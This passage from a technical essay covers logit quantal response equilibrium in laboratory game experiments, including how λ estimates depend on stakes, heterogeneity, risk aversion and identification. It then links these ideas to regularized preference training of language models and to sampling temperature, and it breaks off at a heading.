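| λ per cent | Predicted up | Predicted left | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | −1.386 |
| 1 | 58.7% | 45.2% | −1.360 |
| 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% | −1.356 |
| 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% | −1.375 |
| No limit (Nash) | 50% | 20% | −1.461 |

A model with unrestricted p and q would reach −1.353, so the logit curve comes close to the best possible fit here. The likelihood is quite flat near its peak. With 100 choices by each player, the data would be only about 1.5 times less likely at λ = 1 than at λ = 1.57.

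In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) simulated the same game with a known λ of 1.5. Across 100 experiments of 50 rounds each, the estimates averaged 1.50, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside 1.05 to 1.88. A λ estimated from a small laboratory sample therefore shows little more than that play was neither random nor close to Nash equilibrium.

### Experience

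McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ separately for four blocks of periods. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, reproduced their figures and added a second method. It calculates what each action would have earned against the other side's observed choices, then fits the logit rule to those payoffs. This avoids solving for an equilibrium, so it is much faster in large games.

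| Periods | Observed up, left | Fitted up, left | λ, equilibrium method | λ, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.5%, 38.3% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | infinite | 0 |

The equilibrium column is weak evidence that people learned to play the Nash equilibrium. The estimate of λ doubles between the second block and the third, and the third block fits almost perfectly, but λ falls from the first block to the second. In the last row, one method's estimate implies that players were perfectly rational, while the other's, from the same four periods, implies that they ignored payoffs altogether.

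Both methods are working correctly. In every logit equilibrium of this game, the row player chooses up at least half the time, so the observed 45.5% lies off the curve, and the nearest point by likelihood is the curve's Nash end. The payoff method gives a best-fitting λ of zero because both sides favoured the action that earned less. Row players chose down more often than up, although up paid them more. Their choices made left pay column players more than right, but column players chose left only 28.5% of the time. Bland and Turocy add that the two players together earned less than they would have by tossing coins.

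Westveld and Hoff (2010) modeled the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking the larger share and ending the game. They built their model so that players' errors in judging what a decision is worth could change with repeated play, which improved the fit.

### Estimates from different games

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted games by other experimenters. According to Turocy, they estimated a λ of about 1.3 for a four-action game devised by O'Neill and about 0.25 for a five-action game run by Rapoport and Boebel, again per 1982 cent. By those numbers, O'Neill's players look slightly less rational than Ochs's. But the stakes were different:

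| Game | λ per cent | Largest payoff difference, in cents | λ × difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, periods 17–32 | 1.57 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Ochs, periods 33–48 | 3.31 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| O'Neill | 1.3 | 9.1 | 12 |
| Rapoport and Boebel | 0.25 | 11.4 | 2.9 |

The last column has no units because it multiplies an amount in cents by λ, which is measured in units of 1/cent. Relative to what they could win or lose in a round, O'Neill's players responded more than three times as strongly as any other group. Their λ was lower than that of Ochs's late players only because a cent was a smaller part of the stakes. Which ranking to use depends on whether people respond to money or to how good an action is relative to the others available, and an experiment can test that.

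### Four times the money

In the logit formula, λ always appears multiplied by a payoff difference, so multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect on choices as multiplying λ by four. Bland and Turocy point out that rescaling the payoffs leaves the curve of equilibria where it is and changes only which λ corresponds to each point, so λ is measured in units of inverse utility.

If λ describes a person and payoffs are money, larger prizes should move play along the curve towards the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey tested this with four matching-pennies games in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior* (1999; journal version 2000). Groups of 12 at Caltech played for cents. Game B multiplies the column player's prize in game A by four, and game C multiplies the row player's prizes by four as well. Game D lowers the row player's larger prize.

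The logit column below uses λ = 0.55, with payoffs measured in cents, which is the value that best fits the average choices in game A. The observed figures are averages of the session results that Goeree and colleagues list. Each cell gives the share of up choices, then the share of left choices.

| Game | Row's prizes | Column's prize | Nash | Logit, λ = 0.55 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
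| A | 90 and 10 | 10 | 50%, 10% | 69%, 11% | 64%, 23% |
| B | 90 and 10 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 55%, 10% | 63%, 25% |
| C | 360 and 40 | 40 | 50%, 10% | 55%, 10% | 59%, 26% |
| D | 40 and 10 | 10 | 50%, 20% | 62%, 22% | 55%, 33% |

Game C is game A with every payoff multiplied by four. The model predicts that up falls by 14 points from A to C, but it fell by five. Left should have fallen slightly but rose by three points. The model does even worse between A and B, where quadrupling the column player's prize should have produced nearly all of the predicted drop in up, but up fell by one point.

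McKelvey and colleagues concluded that there was little support in the data for the predicted effect of payoff size, which is a weaker claim than that money had no effect. The four groups that played game C chose up between 57% and 62% of the time, while the six that played game A ranged from 61% to 68%. Fitting λ to game C alone gives about 0.2 for each cent of payoff, compared with 0.55 in game A. The prizes were four times as large in game C, but λ was less than half as large, so the product of the two was only about one and a half times as large.

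Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) mention earlier experiments in which larger payoffs had no significant effect on play. They take this as a sign that people fail to play the Nash equilibrium more because the game is difficult than because they lack motivation.

### Players who differ

McKelvey and colleagues then let λ vary from player to player, and the fit improved significantly. A group of players with different λs can respond less to higher stakes than any single λ would predict.

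Suppose half of a group has λ = 1 and the other half has λ = 5. If one action pays 1 more than the other, the first half chooses it 73% of the time and the second half 99%. The group as a whole chooses it 86% of the time, as people with a λ of 1.83 would. If the difference is only 0.1, the same group behaves like people with a λ of 2.97, and if it is 3, like people with a λ of 1.24. Tripling the difference from 1 to 3 therefore changes the group's choices about as much as doubling λ would at the original stakes. The half with λ = 5 was already choosing the better action nearly every time and could hardly improve, so at high stakes almost all the errors come from the half with λ = 1.

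Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves the general result for symmetric games with two actions. A single λ fitted to a mixed group is always below the group's average, and it approaches the λ of the least rational member as the payoff difference grows. With more than two actions, the bias is common but not guaranteed. In about 8,000 simulations, the fitted λ was below the average in 93% of cases, and overall it was 85% of the average. The theorem doesn't apply directly to matching pennies, which isn't symmetric, though each side's choice probabilities level off in the same way when payoff differences grow.

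The bias also makes it risky to apply an estimate from one game to another. Golman takes an old experiment in which one action always paid 1 more than the other and 90% of the choices were for that action. A uniform group would have λ = log 9, or 2.2. The same data could come from a group in which half the people have a λ of 1.39 and half have a λ of 461. If that group played for one hundredth of the payoffs, its fitted λ would be 108. The example is deliberately extreme, but for any mixture one can still predict that smaller payoffs would lead to errors at least 10% of the time.

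Estimates of λ can vary widely between games even when the players are the same. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, had 74 students play 17 small games once each. Estimated separately for each game, λ ranged from 0.03 to 0.98 per payoff point in 15 games and was infinite in the other two. A single λ estimated for all the games was 0.10, but the hypothesis that one value fit every game was clearly rejected. The students played all the games in the same session, with payoffs on a similar scale, so differences in units or subjects can't explain such a wide range.

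Letting λ differ between players never produced a statistically significant improvement in fit within a single game. Across all the games together, the improvement was significant but small, raising the log-likelihood from −1,192 to −1,183. The average λ in that model was 0.12, higher than the 0.10 estimated when all players shared one λ, as Golman's result would suggest.

Changing what players believe about each other improved the fit more. Rogers and colleagues also fitted a model in which players differ in how strongly they respond to payoffs, and each wrongly assumes that all opponents respond less strongly than they do. This raised the log-likelihood to −1,164 and fit better than the standard model in 15 of the 17 games. So some of the play that looks careless when a model uses a single λ may be careful play by people who underestimate their opponents.

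In a betting game from the same experiment, no single λ could have fitted people's choices well. The second player sometimes knew that betting was sure to pay less than staying out, and sometimes that it was sure to pay more. People bet 5.5% of the time in the first case and 96.7% in the second, while the λ that best fitted the whole game predicted 12.9% and 78.7%. People made few mistakes when the right choice was obvious and many when they had to think about what the other player knew. A single λ implies that a one-cent loss is equally easy to notice in both situations.

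Another of the 17 games was matching pennies with "down" listed twice for the row player and "right" listed twice for the column player. The fitted logit equilibrium gave the two copies of "down" a combined probability of 48%, but people chose them only 22% of the time. A preference game with a uniform reference also gives duplicates too much probability.

### Risk aversion

A logit model fitted to Ochs's data predicts a larger own-prize effect than the row players showed. Goeree and colleagues looked for an explanation in how players value the payoffs. The row players chose as if the big prize were worth less than its face value, which is how people who dislike risk value large prizes.

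One experiment separated risk aversion from noise by using a game in which each player has a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the safe action 53% of the time and the column player chooses the risky one 53% of the time. If players care only about average money, the column player provably chooses the risky action at least half the time in every quantal response equilibrium, however much noise there is. In the experiment, column players chose it 35% of the time and chose the safe action more often in all six groups, so noise alone can't explain their behavior at any value of λ.

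Their remedy is to replace a prize of x with x^(1−r), where r = 0 means indifference to risk and larger values mean stronger aversion. They estimated r and the logit error, which is 1/λ, for three sets of experiments:

| Experiments | Risk aversion r | Logit error |
|---|---|---|
| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.010 |
| Safe and risky actions | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| Games A to D | 0.43 | 0.042 |

The estimates of r are nearly identical, but the error varies fifteenfold. Goeree and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures, and point out that counting in pennies instead of dollars would multiply the error by 100. The people who played the safe-and-risky game also chose between lotteries with the same prizes but no opponent. Those choices gave an r of 0.31, somewhat lower but of the same order.

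With r = 0.43, a prize of 90 cents is worth only 3.5 times as much to the row player as a prize of 10 cents, because 9^0.57 is 3.5. The row player is then indifferent when the column player chooses left 22% of the time, instead of 10%. In games A to C, people chose left 23% to 26% of the time. In game D, the same calculation gives 31%, and people chose left 33% of the time.

With risk aversion alone, the row player would still choose up 50% of the time, because the column player has only one prize to win and so r doesn't affect how left compares with right. Explaining why row players chose up 55% to 64% of the time requires noise as well.

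Risk aversion also weakens the effect of larger payoffs. Multiplying a prize by four multiplies its utility by only 4^0.57, or about 2.2. The combined model predicts almost no change between games B and C, which is roughly what happened. But the risk-neutral fit in the earlier table predicts the same, so this comparison doesn't distinguish the two models. The column player's choices are better evidence for risk aversion.

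The estimate of noise depends heavily on the rest of the model. For Ochs's games, Goeree and colleagues report a noise estimate of 0.66 without risk aversion and 0.010 with it, though part of that drop comes from measuring payoffs on a different scale. A model in which people misjudge probabilities fitted the data almost as well and gave an estimate of 0.47, but its probability curve bent the opposite way from the one psychologists usually find. These comparisons all assume the logit form, and Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that without such restrictions quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour.

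### A human range applied to a market for language models

Researchers who need a plausible λ for a new setting often borrow one. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models companies that sell answers from language models and choose how much computation to spend on each. More computation raises an answer's quality and its price. Users choose company i with probability proportional to exp(βV_i), where V_i is the dollar value of the answer's quality minus its price. They can also choose no company.

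The parameter β plays the same role as λ and is measured in inverse dollars. The paper rescales a human range of 4 to 16 to a range of 800 to 3,200, and its main simulations use 1,000. Someone borrowing a human estimate could easily forget this conversion. Without it, a β of 10 would make users almost indifferent between answers whose values differ by a tenth of a cent.

The factor of 200 preserves people's choices only if differences in value are 200 times smaller in the new units. A difference of 0.5 at λ = 8 and a difference of $0.0025 at β = 1,600 both give odds of 55 to 1. If the new units describe the same amounts of money, the factor only converts units. If the amounts are smaller, using it assumes that people choosing between answers worth fractions of a cent take as much care, relative to the stakes, as people playing for more.

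The fourfold-payoff experiment partly supports that assumption. When all prizes quadrupled, the product of λ and the prizes rose by a factor of about 1.5, which is closer to staying constant than to quadrupling. But a factor of 200 is far outside the range tested, and playing matching pennies against an opponent is a different task from buying a service.

How much rationality a given β implies depends on how the model measures quality. For one set of mathematics problems, the paper values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.008. If this is taken literally, one extra point at the same price would multiply a company's odds by e^8, or about 3,000, and users would be close to perfectly rational. If $0.008 is instead the value of going from 0% to 100% accuracy, one point multiplies the odds by only 1.08. The second reading seems more likely, because the paper finds that the cost of extra samples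 eventually outweighs their benefit to users. At the paper's token prices of around $0.10 per million, 64 answers of 300 tokens each would cost about $0.002, which would hardly matter if every point were worth $0.008.

The main conclusions don't depend much on the borrowed value of β. Artola Velasco and colleagues report similar results for different values. They also prove that above some finite β, every equilibrium between the companies is also an equilibrium when users are perfectly rational. In their experiments, the market was up to 19% less efficient than it could be, because companies gain from selling more computation than is worthwhile.

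The model also applies the logit rule more narrowly than McKelvey and Palfrey did. Only the users choose noisily, while the companies maximize profit without error. One user's choice doesn't affect what another user gets, so β describes demand, and no user has to anticipate anyone else's mistakes. That removes one of the problems Rogers and colleagues found, because users in this market can't have wrong beliefs about each other's rationality.

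### Estimated λ and chosen τ

A λ estimated in the laboratory depends on the game, the payoff units, the players' experience and the people recruited, and it also reflects anything the model of their payoffs leaves out. Only the dependence on units carries over directly to the temperature τ in preference training. If a developer multiplies every reward by four and leaves τ alone, the trained policy moves as far from its reference as it would with the old rewards and a quarter of the temperature. To keep the policy the same, the developer has to multiply τ by four as well.

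Preference games partly avoid this problem because a win rate always lies between zero and one. A τ of 0.008 therefore means the same thing in two preference games, unlike a λ of 1.5 in two experiments. But τ values can't be compared directly when one method uses win rates and the other uses reward scores, as in the summarization experiments.

The other influences on λ have no counterpart in τ. A developer who hires more careful raters, or raters who dislike risky advice, gets a different preference matrix, but τ doesn't change. These differences affect rater consistency, b. Like λ, b comes from human choices and is measured per unit of utility. If half the raters have a b of 1 and half a b of 5, a single b fitted to their comparisons will be below 3, and it will fall further if the pairs they compare differ more in quality.

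Someone who doesn't know the developer's τ and tries to infer it from the model's answers can't make this distinction. In the two-answer game, they would estimate τ by dividing the majority's margin by the change in log-odds between the reference and the trained model. This estimate is correct only at the exact equilibrium. If they examined a Nash-MD run at τ = 0.008 when it was halfway from the reference to the equilibrium, they would estimate a τ of 0.016 and mistake unfinished training for a stronger penalty.

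## The theorem that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour

In the last four periods of Ochs's game with X = 4, players on both sides chose the worse action more often than the better one. No logit equilibrium fitted their choices, but another quantal response equilibrium fits them perfectly. In the general theory, each player adds a random disturbance to the expected payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows from one distribution of the disturbances. Haile and colleagues proved that a researcher who is free to choose the distribution can fit any behaviour.

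### The theorem

In any game with finitely many players and actions where everyone moves at once, any choice probabilities that give every action a positive probability are a quantal response equilibrium for some set of disturbances. This remains true if each player's disturbances must be independent across actions with a mean of zero, or if they must have the same zero-mean distribution for every action. The theorem doesn't cover disturbances that meet both requirements at once.

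The last four periods of Ochs's experiment illustrate the proof with two actions. Column players chose left 28.5% of the time, so up was worth 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 points to a row player and down was worth 0.715. Row players still chose down 54.5% of the time.

With independent disturbances, the payoff of up can stay fixed while the payoff of down rises by 0.6 with probability 54.5% and falls by 0.72 otherwise. The average disturbance is zero. Down is worth 1.315 after the increase, which beats 1.14 for up, and almost nothing after the decrease. A player who always takes the higher total therefore chooses down exactly 54.5% of the time. The same method works for the column players, who chose right 71.5% of the time although it paid 0.09 less than left. Their disturbance adds 0.1 to right with probability 71.5% and subtracts 0.25 otherwise.

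To give both disturbances the same distribution, we can draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1.32 and use it as the disturbance for up. The disturbance for down is that number plus 0.6, minus 1.32 if the sum exceeds 1.32. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range, and subtracting 0.66 from each gives them a mean of zero. Down's disturbance is 0.6 higher than up's in 54.5% of draws and 0.72 lower in the rest. Only this difference affects the choice, so the result is the same as before.

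The equilibrium requirement adds no constraint, because the construction starts from the observed choices. These fix every player's expected payoffs, and the researcher then fits each player's disturbances separately. With more than two actions, the version with independent disturbances handles the actions in order. To get shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first action receives a winning bonus half the time. The second receives one 60% of the time, but this counts only when the first has none, so the second is chosen 30% of the time. The third is chosen the remaining 20%. The theorem requires smooth distributions, so Haile and colleagues replace the isolated bonus values with narrow bell curves.

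A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for the theory by itself, however often people play the game. Haile and colleagues argue that a test needs assumptions about the disturbances and is only as informative as those assumptions. They don't regard their result as a criticism of quantal response equilibrium.

### What the logit form still rules out

Nearly all applications assume that disturbances are both independent and identically distributed. With two actions, the difference between two such disturbances is symmetric around zero, so players must choose the better action at least half the time. This restriction alone rules out the data from Ochs's last block.

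The logit form excludes much more. If two players have three actions each, four numbers describe their choice probabilities. Logit equilibria with a common λ generally form one or more curves in that four-dimensional space, so most behaviour lies off them.

A good fit is still stronger evidence in some games than in others. Haile and colleagues discuss a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's original paper in which players should almost never choose one particular action. Some value of λ then fits nearly any split between the other two, as long as players choose the better one more often. Logit fits well there mainly because it rules out little, so Haile and colleagues recommend working out the range of predictions the model can make before judging its fit.

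### Four axioms

Goeree and colleagues responded to an early draft of the theorem by placing conditions on the choice probabilities themselves. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, each player's response to expected payoffs satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
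- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity restricts behaviour even in a single game. In Ochs's game with X = 4, up pays more than down only if the column player chooses left more than 20% of the time, and right pays more than left only if the row player chooses up more than half the time. Monotonicity therefore requires up to be chosen between 50% and 100% of the time and left between 20% and 50%, a region containing 15% of all possible outcomes. The first three blocks of Ochs's data fall inside this region. The last falls outside, but it covers only four periods, so this may be due to chance.

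Goeree and colleagues repeat the exercise for a similar game and find that one sixth of outcomes qualify. Changing one payoff moves the region of qualifying outcomes elsewhere in the square, and the old and new regions meet only where both players choose each action with equal probability. An experiment with both versions of the game would therefore test the theory even if the disturbances differed between versions. The axioms also imply the own-prize effect.

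Disturbances satisfy monotonicity if they are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the labels of the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They don't have to be independent. Unequal variances can break monotonicity. In the paper's example, three actions have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and their disturbances are normal with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The paper gives the first action's probability as about one half. The correct figure is about 26%, but monotonicity still fails because the second action has a higher payoff than the first and is almost never chosen.

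*Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (Friedman and Mauersberger, 2022) adds symmetry across players and actions to the four axioms. The added conditions narrow the predictions of regular equilibrium but still allow logit. The paper derives the complete set of predictions for almost all two-player, two-action games. For coordination games, the result also identifies the Nash equilibrium that the main logit branch reaches as noise disappears.

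### Comparisons between games

Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare behaviour in several games. The simplest assumes that changing the payoffs doesn't change the distribution of the disturbances, a property called invariance. Suppose we rank the actions by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the next. Under quantal response equilibrium, the top action's probability can't fall, nor can the combined probability of the top two, the top three and so on. The test doesn't require the logit formula or an estimate of λ.

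The experiment with fourfold payoffs allows such a test. Given the observed choices, up paid row players 13 cents more than down in game A and 64 cents more in game C, so they should have chosen it at least as often in C, but its share fell from 64% to 59%. For column players, the advantage of right grew from 2.8 to 7.2 cents, yet its share fell from 77% to 74%. Applying the risk aversion estimated earlier doesn't reverse either prediction. Both drops are small, though, and some groups in game C chose up as often as some in game A.

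Invariance may be the assumption that fails. If people make larger errors when more money is at stake, multiplying the payoffs need not improve their choices. A weaker version assumes only that a player's disturbances don't depend on the opponent's payoffs. Between games A and B, only the column player's prize changed. Column players' share of left choices rose from 23% to 25%, which made up slightly more attractive to row players, and row players' share of up choices barely changed, from 64% to 63%. That gives little reason to reject the weaker assumption.

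Another test removes some of a player's actions. Suppose a player chooses C 80% of the time when the only alternative is A, and 80% of the time when the only alternative is B. Then A's total and B's total each exceed C's at most 20% of the time, so the player must choose C at least 60% of the time when all three are available. This reasoning requires the opponent to behave the same way whichever actions are available, so the test suits games in which only one player's payoffs depend on the other, or in which the player being tested moves first.

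*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) developed a related test and applied it to a series of matching-pennies games. For two games, the test multiplies the change in each choice's probability by the change in its expected payoff, and requires that the sum of these products not be negative. The full test extends this condition to longer cycles of games. It rejected quantal response equilibrium when all players were pooled, but for more than half of the individuals it did not reject quantal response behaviour. The pooled test can therefore reject the theory even when many people respond to payoffs roughly as it assumes.

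According to Haile and colleagues, one earlier formal test rejected a single distribution of disturbances across treatments, and another study found that a single distribution predicted poorly from game to game. One λ did explain how behaviour changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma. Most papers, however, estimated a new λ for each treatment, which loses much of what comparing treatments could test.

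### Wrong beliefs

Quantal response equilibrium also assumes that players know one another's choice probabilities. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested this assumption separately by systematically varying the payoffs and asking people for their beliefs as well as their choices. The data fit the axioms well, except for those that require unbiased beliefs.

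*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) drops the requirement that players' beliefs be correct. Players must choose an action more often the higher the payoff they expect from it. Their beliefs about opponents may be wrong, but must rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' real choices would. The theory has no λ to estimate, and it predicts a region of possible choices instead of a point. Together, the regions contain essentially all regular quantal response equilibria.

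A region can cover at most one quarter of all outcomes when two players have two actions each, and at most 1/36 when they have three. Goeree and Louis use this limit to argue that regular quantal response equilibrium is easy to falsify. But the limit applies to each region separately, and a game can have several. In one of their coordination games, two regions together cover 36% of outcomes. The argument holds on average. If payoffs are independent random draws, a given ranking of three actions has a one in six chance, for each player, of matching the ranking of their payoffs, so all the regions together cover 1/36 of outcomes in the average game. *S Equilibrium (2023)* objects that the regions can still be unrealistically large, even in simple games.

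In their first experiment, people played five matching-pennies games and stated their beliefs each round. The games differed only by constants that raised a player's payoff equally for both of that player's actions. Such constants can't affect a logit equilibrium, yet choices differed significantly between the games. Stated beliefs also differed, and they didn't match actual choices in any of the games. People chose the best reply to their own stated beliefs 65% of the time. Average choices fell inside the predicted region.

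A second experiment used a three-action game with a region that logit equilibrium can't reach at any λ. According to a cluster analysis, 62% of choices fell in that region.

These results are strong evidence against logit and correct beliefs, but weaker evidence against the four axioms. A rule that makes choice probabilities proportional to a power of the payoff satisfies the axioms when payoffs are positive, and its predictions change when a constant is added to the payoffs. The mistaken assumption may therefore be that adding a constant doesn't affect the noise.

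### Any policy is an equilibrium for some reference

In a preference game, the free choice of a reference does what the free choice of disturbances does in the theorem. Take any preference matrix P, any τ above zero and any policy π that gives every answer a positive probability. Define the reference

μ(y) ∝ π(y)·exp(−P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Multiplying μ(y) by exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) cancels the exponential and gives π(y). So π satisfies the equilibrium condition, and it is the only equilibrium for this reference because Munos and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique. This result follows directly from the equilibrium condition, but no published source appears to state it.

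Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, but a policy gives answer 1 only 10% of the time. By the two-answer formula, training at τ = 0.1 multiplies the reference's odds of answer 1 by about 20. The policy's odds are 1 to 9, so it is the exact equilibrium if the reference's odds were about 1 to 181, which means the reference gave answer 2 about 99.4% of the time. At τ = 0.008, the same policy is an equilibrium if the reference gave answer 1 about six times in 10^18.

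The calculation is simpler than the proof for games between people because the reference adds a fixed bonus of τ log μ(y) to each answer. The theorem allows no fixed bonuses, since disturbances must average zero, so its proof must rely on their spread or correlation. A 1994 result by Steven Berry, which Haile and colleagues cite, is closer to this calculation. Berry kept the distribution of disturbances fixed and showed that exactly one set of average payoffs, up to a common constant, reproduces any given choice shares.

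*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback (2024)* notes that an equilibrium policy and its reference have the same set of possible answers, so the equilibrium policy assigns zero probability to an answer only if the reference does too.

### When the reference is public

A developer normally knows the reference before preference training starts, whereas economists never observe the disturbances in people's heads. If the reference in the example had given answer 1 with probability 10%, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 would give it with probability 69%, so a model still at 10% would not be at equilibrium.

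The claim that a model is a regularized equilibrium is therefore testable only if the developer publishes μ, τ and P, and doesn't choose the reference after seeing the model's behaviour. If training reset the reference, μ is the one used in the last round. P has to be the preference model used in training, because an outsider who recruits other raters might only discover that those raters disagree with that model.

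An outsider who has all three can apply the earlier check on win rates and log-probabilities. An outsider who doesn't know τ can still apply a weaker check, which is that the win rates of all answers must lie on one straight line when plotted against log(π/μ). The slope of that line is τ. The test needs at least three answers because any two points lie on a line.

The 90–10 cycle with a reference of 80% A, trained at τ = 0.1, shows that the test can detect a different training target. The second pair of columns is for a policy whose opponent was a mixture with 12.5% of the reference:

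| Answer | Equilibrium: log(π/μ) | Win rate | Mixed opponent: log(π/μ) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.65 | 0.39 | −0.75 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| C | 1.45 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.60 |

For the equilibrium, the slope is 0.10 both from A to B and from B to C. For the other policy, the two slopes differ (0.17 and 0.04), so no τ makes it a regularized equilibrium with that reference.

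### Recovering preferences from a policy

An outsider who trusts that a model is at equilibrium could instead try to learn what its raters preferred. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for two-player zero-sum games with an entropy bonus and a known temperature. If the players have m and n actions, their choice probabilities give m + n − 2 linear equations for the payoffs. The payoff table has mn entries, so these equations alone seldom determine it.

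A preference game gives even fewer equations, because both players use the same policy. With n answers, there are n − 1 equations for n(n − 1)/2 unknown preferences. Three answers give two equations for three unknowns, and 100 answers give 99 equations for 4,950 unknowns. A known reference μ changes the equations only by replacing log π(y) with log π(y) − log μ(y).

The missing information can include whether any answer is a majority winner. The 90–10 cycle has no majority winner. With the same reference and temperature, its equilibrium policy is also the equilibrium if raters prefer C to B by 60 to 40, B to A by 61 to 39 and C to A by 71 to 29, and then C is the majority winner. We can infer from the policy how often each answer beats the policy's own output, but those win rates are the same in both cases.

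Liao and colleagues get around the shortage by assuming that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features of the actions. The weights are then unique if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights. Otherwise, their method returns a set that contains every solution consistent with the data. When the weights are unique, the squared error in the recovered table shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed plays. The proof requires the estimated probabilities to be accurate to within the probability of the rarest action, which sampling could never achieve for whole texts. But an outsider with the language model's weights can read the log-probabilities directly.

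Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, consider the case where the temperature is also unknown. As with λ, behaviour then determines only the ratio of payoffs to temperature. They recover both by assuming that the overall size of the payoff weights is known, that there are enough independent equations, and that play isn't uniform. If the assumed size is five times too small, the estimated temperature is also five times too small, but the relative weights of the features are still right.

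In a preference game, the fixed scale of win rates narrows the possible values of τ a little. If training multiplied the odds between two answers by 20, the majority's margin above 50%, divided by τ, is about 3. The majority could be 80% with τ = 0.1, or 65% with τ = 0.05. But the margin can't exceed one half, so τ can't exceed 0.167.

If the reference is also secret, we can learn nothing about the raters from the policy, because for every preference table there is a reference that makes the policy its equilibrium. Haile and colleagues similarly conclude that people's observed choices in a single game contain no information about the payoffs when the payoffs are unknown and the disturbances are unrestricted.

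## Language models as players: fitted rationality and sampling temperature

An economist can give a language model the rules of matching pennies, record its choices over many conversations and fit a λ to them. With a uniform reference, a regularized equilibrium is a logit equilibrium with λ = 1/τ, but the fitted λ does not estimate the τ used in training because the two parameters belong to different games. In training, the actions are whole answers and the payoffs are shares of raters, whereas the experiment uses two letters as actions and dollar amounts in a prompt as payoffs.

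The sampling temperature, T, also affects the choices. Whoever runs the model sets it, and the software divides each possible next token's logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities. At T = 1 the model uses its trained probabilities. Lower values shift probability toward the more likely tokens, and at T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

### Sampling temperature and the equilibrium

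Suppose for now that T acts on whole answers. Sampling then raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so a policy trained to the regularized equilibrium becomes

π_T(y) ∝ μ(y)^(1/T) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/(τT)).

The preference term looks as if training had used a temperature of τT, but the reference term has changed too, and the win rates are still against π*, not the policy users now see.

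In the two-answer game, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds by T, so no positive temperature can change which answer is more common. Suppose 80% of raters prefer an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time. Training at τ = 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 17%. Halving τ would raise it to 80%, but sampling the trained model at T = 0.5 lowers it to 4%, because the other answer is still more probable after training.

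*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes a case in which a KL penalty and a sampling temperature have the same effect. The scores and the reference in that case come from the same logits, so both adjustments scale the same differences. In a preference game, the two would be equivalent only if win rates rose in proportion to the reference's log-probabilities, and there is no reason to expect raters' preferences to follow that pattern.

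With a uniform reference, the problem disappears when there are two answers but not when there are three. In the earlier colour example, blue was the majority winner, yet the equilibrium at τ = 1 gave red 37%, blue 36% and green 27%. Sampling that policy at T = 0.1 gives red 57% and blue 40%, whereas training at τ = 0.1 would have given blue 64%.

Lowering the sampling temperature can also make a policy easier to beat. In the 90–10 cycle with a reference of 80% A, the best reply to the τ = 0.1 equilibrium is C, which wins 60% of comparisons. Halving τ lowers the best reply's win rate to 55%, whereas sampling from the τ = 0.1 equilibrium at T = 0.5 raises it to 66%. At T = 0 the model always answers C, and raters prefer B to C in 90% of comparisons.

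Changing τ after training requires both the trained model and the reference model. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) show how to do this for reward-based training. To imitate a model trained at τ/k, they add k times the trained model's logits to (1 − k) times the reference's. With k = 2, this gives the correct 80% in the two-answer example. They report that the result behaves much like a retrained model, though running two models doubles the time and memory. The method is less suitable for preference games with cycles, because it keeps the win rates from the original training. In the 90–10 cycle it would give C 80%, while a policy retrained at τ = 0.05 would give C 40%.

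Real software applies T to one token at a time, which can give different results from applying it to whole answers. Suppose a model starts with "No" 40% of the time and always stops there, and otherwise starts with "The" and continues in one of ten equally likely ways. "No" is by far the most likely single answer. Applying T = 0.5 to whole answers would raise its probability to 82%, but applying it to each token lowers it to 31%, because "The" is the more likely first token.

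### What a fitted λ would contain

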